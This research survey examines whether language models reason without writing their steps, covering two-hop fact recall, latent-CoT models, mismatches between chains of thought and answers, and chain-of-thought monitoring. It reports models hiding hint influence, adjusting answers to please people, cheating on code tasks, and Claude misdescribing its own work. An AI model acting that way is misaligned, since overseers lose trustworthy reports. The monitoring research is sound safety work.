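Biran and colleagues suspected that the first hop sometimes finishes after the layers that store the second fact have already run. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and let the model continue from there, which gave it a second run through some of its layers. This corrected 32% to 66% of the answers that a model had gotten wrong despite knowing both facts.

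These rates overstate what the method could do in practice. Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some repairs could be due to chance. Their filter also can't exclude every answer a model memorized from its training text. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) still treats as open whether models split such questions into hops or store the combined relation directly.

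### Facts that no model had seen

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out memorized answers by training four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about fictional people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two facts were always in separate documents. The training data also included two-hop questions with answers for 450 of the couples, so the models had examples of chaining to learn from.

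On the other 243 couples, the models did well when they could write out the steps. When they had to name the city immediately, they scored no better than chance, although they could recall each fact separately.

Balesni and colleagues then tested whether models fail because the facts are stored in the wrong order across layers. They trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed to chain them. An extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity didn't help either. So layer order isn't the only obstacle, at least for newly learned facts.

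The result changed when only the first fact was invented. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and it already had the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. It could supply the second fact only about 65% of the time, so it chained the facts in nearly a third of the cases where that was possible.

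No training text connected Nadia with Odersky, so the model had to link them through Scala. This is strong evidence that an ordinary model can compose two facts, although it doesn't show where in the network that happens.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent "Hay" differently when it is about to write the name than when it looks up facts about Hay. Writing the name would get around this mismatch, because the token would re-enter the first layer as an ordinary input. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why models succeed when one of the facts is invented but fail when both are.

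The models also sometimes succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Success with a shared training document is weaker evidence of chaining, because a model that sees Russ and Showing together can learn to connect them directly. When both facts are in the prompt, the model still has to combine them, but it can find them through attention without retrieving them from its parameters.

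A model can also chain facts and use a shortcut at the same time. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found both a two-hop mechanism and a direct route to the answer.

### Three hops in recent models

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, returned to real facts but combined largely unrelated ones. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the year is 1937. Greenblatt chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The dataset also avoids phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is practically another name for Andrew Johnson, so identifying him hardly counts as a hop.

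One three-hop question asks for the day of the month on which a Nobel physics laureate was born, where the year of the prize is 1900 plus the atomic number of iodine. The model has to recall that iodine's atomic number is 53, that Frits Zernike won the 1953 prize, and that Zernike was born on the 16th. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered this question correctly. The table shows the overall scores with and without a count from 1 to 300 after the question.

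| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with counting | Three hops | Three hops, with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The older GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the whole dataset right when it could write out its reasoning, so knowing the facts was not the difficulty.

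On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. If Gemini 3 Pro always recalled the first fact and completed each further hop 60% of the time, it would get 36% of three-hop questions right, close to the actual 34%, and about 22% of four-hop questions. Its much lower four-hop score suggests that something other than accumulating errors stops the chain. Running out of layers is an obvious candidate.

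Another test complicates that explanation. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed and repeated the problem several times. The model then solved two-hop and three-hop problems perfectly and four-hop problems more than 75% of the time. So four dependent steps can fit within this model's layers if each only requires finding a matching entry in the prompt. Retrieving a fact from the parameters probably takes more layers per hop.

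Greenblatt also compared adding two facts with using their sum to look up a third, as in the step from 80 to mercury. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it only had to add two facts, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it got 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The second set of questions didn't use atomic numbers as starting facts, but questions that used them in the first set were about as hard as the others, so looking up another fact from the sum seems to account for most of the drop.

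The counting tokens nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score but added almost no depth. As with the equations that DeepSeek V3 solved better with filler, the extra positions may help the model retrieve the right values rather than take more steps in sequence. Repeating the question helped about as much as the counting tokens did.

Gemini's scores carry an additional uncertainty because users can't switch off its written reasoning. Greenblatt prefilled each reply and marked the answer wrong if any reasoning came back, but still estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that unreported reasoning had inflated the results significantly. The scores on four-hop questions are evidence against this, since a model that was writing out its steps should have done much better.

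Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are closed models, so outsiders can't check whether 53 and Zernike appear in their hidden states. The evidence that they chain facts is that the likely shortcuts would have scored much lower than the models did. This evidence supports composition of up to three steps, but only on a fairly narrow range of question types.

### Feeding a vector back

Latent-CoT models are a different case, because researchers train them to use unwritten steps. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, describe how Coconut feeds its own vectors back:

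1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens latent mode.
2. It takes the last layer's vector at that position and feeds it into the first layer at the next position, where a token's vector would normally go.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times.
4. A closing marker returns it to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

Each vector adds depth to the computation, as a written token would. Training starts with written chains of thought, and each later stage replaces one more written step with vectors until no written steps remain. Training optimizes predictions of only the remaining text, so the model can put anything useful in the vectors.

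Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 in this way on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. The model reads statements such as "every A is a B" and then decides, for example, whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Coconut got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote its steps. When they converted the vectors into word probabilities, several possible next categories appeared at once. They concluded that the model was running a breadth-first search, which explores all branches in parallel.

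### Puzzles that don't need the vectors

Later work casts doubt on this explanation. Aswal and colleagues found that removing the vectors hardly changed Coconut's score on these puzzles. According to *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), removing them changed at most 1.0% of predictions in GPT-2 and in three sizes of another model, SmolLM2.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, identified where the advantage came from. They studied Coconut and another design, CODI, which trains one network both to write its reasoning and to replace it with vectors. CODI's training makes the hidden state just before the answer in vector mode more like the corresponding state in writing mode. On ProsQA and a similar set of puzzles, both designs usually reached the same answer without any of their six vectors.

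They then trained networks that could answer immediately, after writing out steps, or after a series of vectors. With the training data held equal, Coconut's vectors gave no advantage over an immediate answer on the puzzles, and CODI's made a difference of at most 0.4 points. Models trained only on questions and answers had done worse because they had never seen the worked solutions, so the benefit came from training on those solutions rather than from extra steps when answering.

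Hao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as Coconut used more vectors. But with fewer vectors, GPT-2 had to write out the rest of the solution, and it often made mistakes in doing so. The experiment therefore compared vectors with written steps rather than with no intermediate steps at all.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, ran a different test on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, giving each model the intermediate steps it had produced for an unrelated question. This swap lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 62.8% to 43.4% when the steps were written, but left it almost unchanged, from 60.9% to 61.0%, when they were Coconut's vectors. Across the four models, swapping written steps changed 53% to 75% of answers, while swapping vectors changed 8% to 23%.

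Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's vectors are placeholders and that the model relies on shortcuts. This test fits the first claim well, but they trained the vectors on logic puzzles and swapped them on general-knowledge questions, where the model may have little use for them. Even if the model ignores the vectors, it may not be taking a shortcut, since it could have worked out the answer in an ordinary forward pass.

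### Arithmetic in the vectors

The vectors matter much more in arithmetic, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that both designs needed at least some of them. In one problem, someone completes three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model must find the total time. In a GPT-2 version of Coconut, the values 30, 40 and 70 ranked first at three different vectors, in that order, with formatting symbols in between.

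Researchers found a complete correct solution in the vectors for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and less often when the answer was wrong. Their search was fairly lenient, because they checked the ten highest-ranked tokens at each vector and accepted any of several valid solutions. They also tested candidate steps by altering the question and checking whether the decoded values changed as expected. This shows that the values track the question, but not that the model uses them.

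Swapping vectors between problems provides evidence that models can chain steps without writing them. In a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B, the third and fifth of six vectors hold the two intermediate values of three-step word problems. Accuracy stays the same when either vector is replaced with an average vector from other problems that share its value, but falls when the replacement is for a different value. Putting a new value in the fifth vector also shifts the answer towards the one that value implies, far more often than a random vector does. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) likewise describes earlier work in which CODI's vectors alternate between storing and computing.

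So the intermediate values are present and the answer depends on them, but it is less clear whether the vectors let a model do anything new. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-way networks, Coconut's vectors improved arithmetic scores by less than a point over immediate answers. CODI's vectors raised scores by 5.9 points with GPT-2 but lowered them by 2.4 with Llama. A network can learn to rely on its vectors for work that the same network, with similar training, could do in one pass.

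### Where the steps stop

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which the number of steps can grow. Starting with s₁ = x₁, the model has to update a running value with each new input:

sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1) modulo 50.

With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the running value starts at 6, becomes 5 (55 modulo 50), and ends at 21. A three-layer CODI model learned this task. On two-step problems like this one, the logit lens could recover the middle value (here, 5) at all six vectors.

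Liang and Pan then ran the model with a wrong second input and restored hidden states from the correct run. Restoring the state at the opening marker, after the second layer, recovered 100% of the lost accuracy. Restoring it at the first vector recovered about 80%, at the second about 70% in the earlier layers, and at the later vectors none. The middle value was therefore still readable in later vectors that no longer affected the answer. It had also begun to form at the opening marker, before the model fed back any vector, so even here an ordinary pass did much of the computation. The last input took a separate route, directly to the position where the model produces its answer.

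On three-step problems, both middle values appeared. On problems with four or more steps, usually only the last one or two middle values did. The model's success also depended on the modulus, as these scores for sequences of up to 32 tokens show.

| Modulus | Written steps | CODI | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 48 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

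CODI did just as badly with the other two primes tested, 43 and 47. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information about earlier steps each update erases. Modulo 48, multiplying by 24 always gives 0 or 24, so almost nothing before that step affects the answer. A model can therefore get many answers right by following only the last few steps. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any of the inputs keeps all possible values distinct, so the answer depends on the whole sequence.

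CODI's high score with 48 therefore doesn't show that it can carry out 30 steps. The method works for two or three steps, but on longer problems it exploits a feature of the task. Liang and Pan's networks had only two to seven layers, and larger ones may do better. But increasing the number of vectors from one to as many as 20 did not reliably produce a longer chain on 31-step problems.

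## Does a mismatch between the text and the answer show hidden reasoning?

A mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its answer shows that the text is incomplete or wrong. It doesn't show that the model took further steps without writing them down, because recall, a simple bias or a harmless slip can produce the same mismatch. Researchers have reported chains of thought that continue after the model has settled on an answer, chains that fail even though the model's hidden states are useful, chains that omit something that influenced the answer, and invalid chains that still help. Each of these findings needs further evidence to count as hidden reasoning.

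### Text that continues after the answer has formed

Reasoning models often keep writing when their answer is no longer in doubt. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions with four options. They cut each chain of thought off at many points and predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

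- A probe read the hidden states at all the positions so far.
- A prompt forced the model to choose an option at once.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and reported which option, if any, the first model had settled on.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the text reader couldn't identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and generally improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the accuracy of the probe and the text reader changed along the chain. A mismatch of 0 means the two accuracies rose at the same rate.

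| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's response to a question about the term "New World Order" is a clear case. The probe was more than 90% confident in option B before R1 had written anything, and its confidence did not change. But R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

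Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative", though their explanation doesn't require any pretence. Training rewards the outcome, which tends to keep the text relevant but doesn't push a model to be brief or to state its conclusion early. They also note that MMLU questions mostly test recall. If R1 retrieved the meaning of the term in a single lookup, its early answer involved no unwritten chain of steps.

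The text reader's instructions also affect the size of the gap. Boppana and colleagues let it reply "N/A" to discourage it from working out the answer itself. The gap therefore measures what R1 had disclosed so far rather than what a knowledgeable reader could have predicted. Someone who knew the term might well have predicted from the question alone that R1 would choose B.

The figure of 0.227 for GPT-OSS on the harder questions is better evidence for hidden reasoning, because recall alone should rarely answer them. But the probe predicts only a letter from A to D, so it can't distinguish a model that has worked through several steps from one that rates one option as more plausible than the rest.

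Even on the easier questions, some of the text reflected the hidden states. In 215 of R1's 522 chains, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations made up 2.0% of the steps in those chains and 4.5% in the others. An "aha" in the text is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues found that such remarks did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's confidence.

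### Answers that form as the model writes

The results differ for arithmetic with several steps. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Worked examples showed the models how to copy out the equations and then write B = 5, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each value at every layer and token position, and tested it on problems that were not in its training data. The table gives the best probe's accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

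| Problem | Value | Steps needed to compute it | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| Two steps | A (answer) | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| Three steps | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| Three steps | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| Three steps | A (answer) | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time, or somewhat more often if some digits are more common than others. So when Qwen finished reading a problem, its hidden states held partial information about the one-step values but little about the final answer.

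The low scores call for some caution because Kudo and colleagues used probes that read one position at a time, which could have missed information spread across the question. In the experiments by Boppana and colleagues, single-position probes did little better than chance, while the probe that combined positions succeeded.

Their intervention makes this less likely. They copied hidden states from a second problem into the first and checked which number Qwen wrote for B. Replacing the states at "B = 2 + 3" in the chain often produced the second problem's number, but replacing them at the same equation in the question had almost no effect. Qwen evidently computed the 5 from the equation it had just repeated in the chain. In other model families, the states at the question had a weak influence.

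Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains are faithful to the final answer. Their experiments establish this only in a limited sense, because they changed the hidden states while keeping the rest of the written chain fixed. The experiments therefore could not detect any influence of the question's hidden states on what the model writes.

The two studies are compatible, since one found early answers mainly where recall was enough and the other used problems that need a calculation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found a similar pattern within mathematics. It used the logit lens to track the correct answer in 11 languages, on an easier and a harder benchmark. Early answers largely disappeared on the harder one, in every language and at every model size.

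### Right answers from failed chains

The hidden states from a wrong chain of thought can help a model reach the right answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this on the 1,319 problems in the test set of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of them when it wrote out its steps and 8.7% when the prompt told it to give only the number.

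The researchers saved the hidden states at every token of each written chain. They then ran the answer-only prompt for the same problem, replaced the state at its last position with one of the saved states, and let the model continue for up to 400 tokens. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one replacement led to the right answer. At least one also did so for 205 of the 211 problems on which Llama's written chain had failed.

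This figure is weaker than it sounds, because a problem counts as recovered if just one replacement works. A chain of 150 tokens allows about 2,400 replacements across the layers tested. On the problems with failed chains, the median success rate was only 8.1%.

What the model wrote after a replacement matters even more.

| Llama's output after the replacement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% |
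| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Only a final answer | 10.8% |

When Llama wrote only a final answer, it did little better than the 8.7% it achieved without any replacement. Most of the successes came when it wrote out a new solution. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150%. The original chain put his profit at $120,000. After a replacement from the word "increases", Llama solved the problem again in text, writing that the house was now worth $200,000 and correctly concluding that he had made $70,000.

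Mehrafarin and colleagues did not compare this with giving Llama many fresh attempts at the failed problems. A model that usually succeeds when it writes out its steps would probably solve many of these problems on a second or third try, without using the failed chain.

To control for general disturbance, the researchers took a sample of 100 problems and swapped the replacements that had worked for random vectors of the same size. The model still reached the right answer 20.7% of the time. When they gradually rotated the saved state away from its original direction, the success rate fell correspondingly. The content of the states therefore accounts for most of the effect, but that content isn't necessarily a solution.

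The location of the useful states suggests that they usually don't contain a finished solution. Replacements from the first quarter of a chain worked 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% from the last quarter. States at verbs worked 41.8% of the time, and states at the results of arithmetic steps 19.2%. If the failed chains contained finished solutions that the model hadn't written down, states at the later tokens and at the results should have worked best. The early words seem to carry an interpretation of the problem, or a tendency to solve it in steps, that becomes useful once the model starts writing.

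Kudo and colleagues offer better evidence that a specific value was lost. When Llama 3.2 3B gave a wrong answer, they could often use a probe to decode the correct value at an earlier token. They show individual cases and do not establish the cause. A correct intermediate value can thus be present in the hidden states without reaching the text, though one such value does not amount to a chain of steps.

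### Influences that the text leaves out

A chain of thought can omit the main reason for an answer. In an experiment described in the news article *Reasoning for No Reason*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated option A. When a model switched to the hinted option, another model checked whether the chain of thought referred to the hint. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%.

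The text therefore did not reliably show what had caused the answer. But a hint that names an option can affect the answer in a single step. Attention at the answer position could pick up the letter A from the hint and raise its score, without intermediate values or further inference. *Reasoning for No Reason* raises a similar caveat, that a model could repeat the hinted answer without needing a chain of thought. The experiment shows that something unwritten affected the answer, which is enough to establish residual computation but not hidden reasoning.

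A model may also omit a hint without meaning to conceal it. One of the six kinds of hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, and a person who used that answer without saying so would look dishonest. Other hints were innocuous, such as a user's tentative opinion.

To establish concealment, researchers would have to show that the model left the hint out because of how a reader would react. Comparing answers with and without the hint can't show that. A simpler explanation for the omission is that training on correct answers doesn't specifically reward a model for reporting everything that influenced its answer.

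### A sum and its explanation

A model's explanation of its own arithmetic can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other determines its last digit. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

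Claude gave this explanation after answering, so it wasn't a chain of thought that could have helped produce the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. It could therefore describe the school method without trying to hide the method it used.

Claude does structured work in this example that it doesn't write down, since the sum's approximate size and last digit are both partial results. But the evidence for that structure comes from tracing the network, not from the mismatch. If Claude had memorized that 36 + 59 = 95, it would probably still have described the school method.

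Bayes' rule makes the point general. The odds that a model took unwritten steps change as follows:

odds after the mismatch = odds before × P(mismatch | unwritten steps) / P(mismatch | something simpler).

In the addition example, the two probabilities are about equal, so the fraction is close to 1. Learning of the mismatch should therefore barely change anyone's mind.

Anthropic also checked Claude's written solutions to harder calculations against its internal activity. For the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal representation of the intermediate step Claude wrote down, the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Claude reported more work there than they could find, which is the opposite of what we would expect from hidden reasoning.

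Researchers traced the network and found that when Claude received a suggested answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. For instance, if the last step multiplies by 5 and the suggested answer is 4, the step before it must give 0.8. Claude has to work out the 0.8 from the suggested answer without writing that calculation down, so this mismatch involves more than a simple bias.

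### Invalid steps and correct answers

Text can also improve a model's answers without being a valid derivation. *Beyond Semantics* reports maze experiments in which training on the working for other mazes did little harm. Reinforcement learning made the solutions more accurate but did not make the written working more valid. The length of the working also had little to do with how much computation a problem required.

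Mazes are far from ordinary reasoning, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses school mathematics instead. Its word problems come from a generator called iGSM and involve quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of organs in each manatee and the number of manatees in each salt marsh. Because iGSM records every dependency, a program can check each written step. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small.

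Researchers trained small transformers, with 124 million parameters, on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with as many as 23. One model was trained only on valid solutions. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid solution. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

This may look as though the model was reaching the right answer by some unwritten route, but the errors themselves often offer a simpler explanation. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid solutions:

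- In 234, a step used the wrong quantity, but the swap or the step's result left the value unchanged.
- In 119, a wrong value later got multiplied by zero.
- In 24, a wrong value either led to the right answer by coincidence or played no further part.
- In 352, the checking program couldn't parse the text.
- The remaining 21 had other errors, such as naming a quantity that wasn't in the problem.

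If two quantities both equal 21, for example, using one in place of the other makes the derivation invalid but leaves the sum unchanged. The written calculation still gives the right number, so the answer doesn't require a hidden correction. The unparseable solutions are harder to interpret because the checker can't identify which parts are correct.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged solutions. For some, they scrambled the words and numbers in the opening sentences into a single block and left the rest intact. For others, they substituted the solution to a different problem. None of these models produced any valid solutions, but their accuracy varied widely.

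| Solutions used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, so the last two rows show almost no ability beyond 15 operations.

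The scrambled solutions were invalid, but they helped the model. On problems with 15 operations, the model with 30% of the sentences scrambled was right three times as often as a model that wrote no solution. The scrambled block still contained names and values that later tokens could attend to. Text can therefore preserve the results a model needs to continue, even when the text isn't a valid derivation.

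The model that wrote solutions from other problems, by contrast, scored below the model that wrote nothing, so its correct answers must have come from computation that the text didn't record. That computation was enough for short problems but not for long ones. In the mazes, mismatched working had still helped, even on unfamiliar types. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the content of the text matters more in the harder iGSM problems because they require more serial computation.

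A valid solution with no unnecessary steps may come from habit. In training, every question was about the quantity at the end of the chain of dependencies. When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity instead, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in larger problems. Most of the extra calculations led towards the answer to the original question. A short solution to the usual question therefore doesn't show that the model had planned which quantities it needed.

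Puduppully and colleagues do not conclude that an invalid solution means the model did no useful reasoning internally. They did not measure whether the text faithfully recorded the computation, and they warn against applying their percentages to much larger models.

### When the unwritten work has structure

Some mismatches involve organized computation that the text leaves out. Wang argues that hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation before the text fully shows it, and cites models that could stop writing early with little or no loss of accuracy.

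Boppana and colleagues found the same with R1. They stopped each chain once the probe's confidence reached a chosen threshold, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% threshold preserved 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also preserved 97% and saved half the tokens. Much of the later text was therefore unnecessary, even on hard questions. This supports Wang's claim about timing, but R1 may have worked out the answer in the first half of the text.

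The iGSM model that wrote no solutions is a better example of unwritten work. It correctly answered 98.2% of problems with five operations, 72.9% with nine and 58.2% with ten. It probably didn't memorize the answers, because the generator can produce more than 90 trillion kinds of solution, even without counting variations in the numbers. To answer so many new problems, the model presumably had to combine several quantities within its 12 layers. But a problem with nine operations may need fewer than nine sequential steps, because assigning a value counts as an operation and a transformer can carry out independent operations at the same time.

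Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use an intermediate fact without writing it. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin as the state's capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

The model also planned ahead when it wrote poetry. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it", and before starting the second line, the model had activated a representation of "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. When that representation was suppressed, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When "green" was inserted, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The hidden states contained a specific plan that shaped the whole line, but the plan became visible a few words later, when the model wrote the rhyme.

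These findings rule out the view that every mismatch comes from recall or a crude bias. The decisive evidence was that changing a particular intermediate value changed the output predictably, or that a model solved new problems with no text to rely on. The Dallas example has no mismatch, since "Austin" is correct and nothing in the reply is false or missing.

Such evidence still takes a lot of work to get. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand a circuit. A chain of thought with thousands of words is well beyond what the method can handle now.

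### Reading chains of thought as a safety check

A company that monitors chains of thought for signs of misconduct doesn't need them to be complete. It needs them to reveal enough about the behaviour it is looking for. The hint experiment shows why evidence of this kind is one-sided. Suppose that a hint decides a model's answer in 20% of cases, that the model mentions the hint in a quarter of those, and that it never mentions a hint it didn't use. A mention is then conclusive. Silence lowers the probability that the hint decided the answer only from 20% to about 16%:

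(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16.

The 20% figure is hypothetical. At Claude's measured rate of disclosure, a chain of thought that mentions no improper influence is weak evidence that none affected the answer.

Other kinds of behaviour are easier to detect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. Its 13 evaluations use three kinds of test. Some change the model's situation and check whether the monitor can identify why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solution paths, which experts list in advance, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

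OpenAI found most leading reasoning models of the time "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs, so the text was informative despite what it may have left out. The weakest result, with very low monitorability, came from a test of whether models disclose that they are adjusting an answer to please someone. A tendency to please, like a hint, could influence an answer without requiring any written steps.

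Models that wrote longer chains tended to be easier to monitor. This fits the finding that R1's text and hidden states progressed together on hard questions. When a task requires more dependent steps than a model can fit into its layers, some results have to pass through the text, where a monitor might see them.

But Puduppully and colleagues point out that a monitor could read a chain that the model depends on and still see the wrong derivation. In their experiments, invalid solutions became more common as the problems grew harder than those in training. They conclude that reliability on familiar tasks doesn't guarantee reliability on unfamiliar ones. For many safety purposes, though, a monitor doesn't need a valid derivation. For example, a plan to cheat could be obvious in a chain that also contains a wrong intermediate sum.

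The choice of model also affects how easy the chain of thought is to monitor. OpenAI trained models of different sizes and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its chain of thought was easier to monitor. However, the small model needs more computation to produce an answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the comparison.

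Asking a model follow-up questions about its earlier behaviour also helped the monitor, but less so when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new chain of thought. The chains of thought apparently revealed more than the replies, which is a practical reason to keep raw chains of thought available to monitors even if they are incomplete.

OpenAI also examined two of its large reinforcement-learning runs and found no substantial loss of monitorability, but it does not rule out a loss with much more training. Its tests may not be realistic enough to predict how well monitoring works outside the tests. They predate Astra, whose recurrent depth may allow more computation between written tokens.
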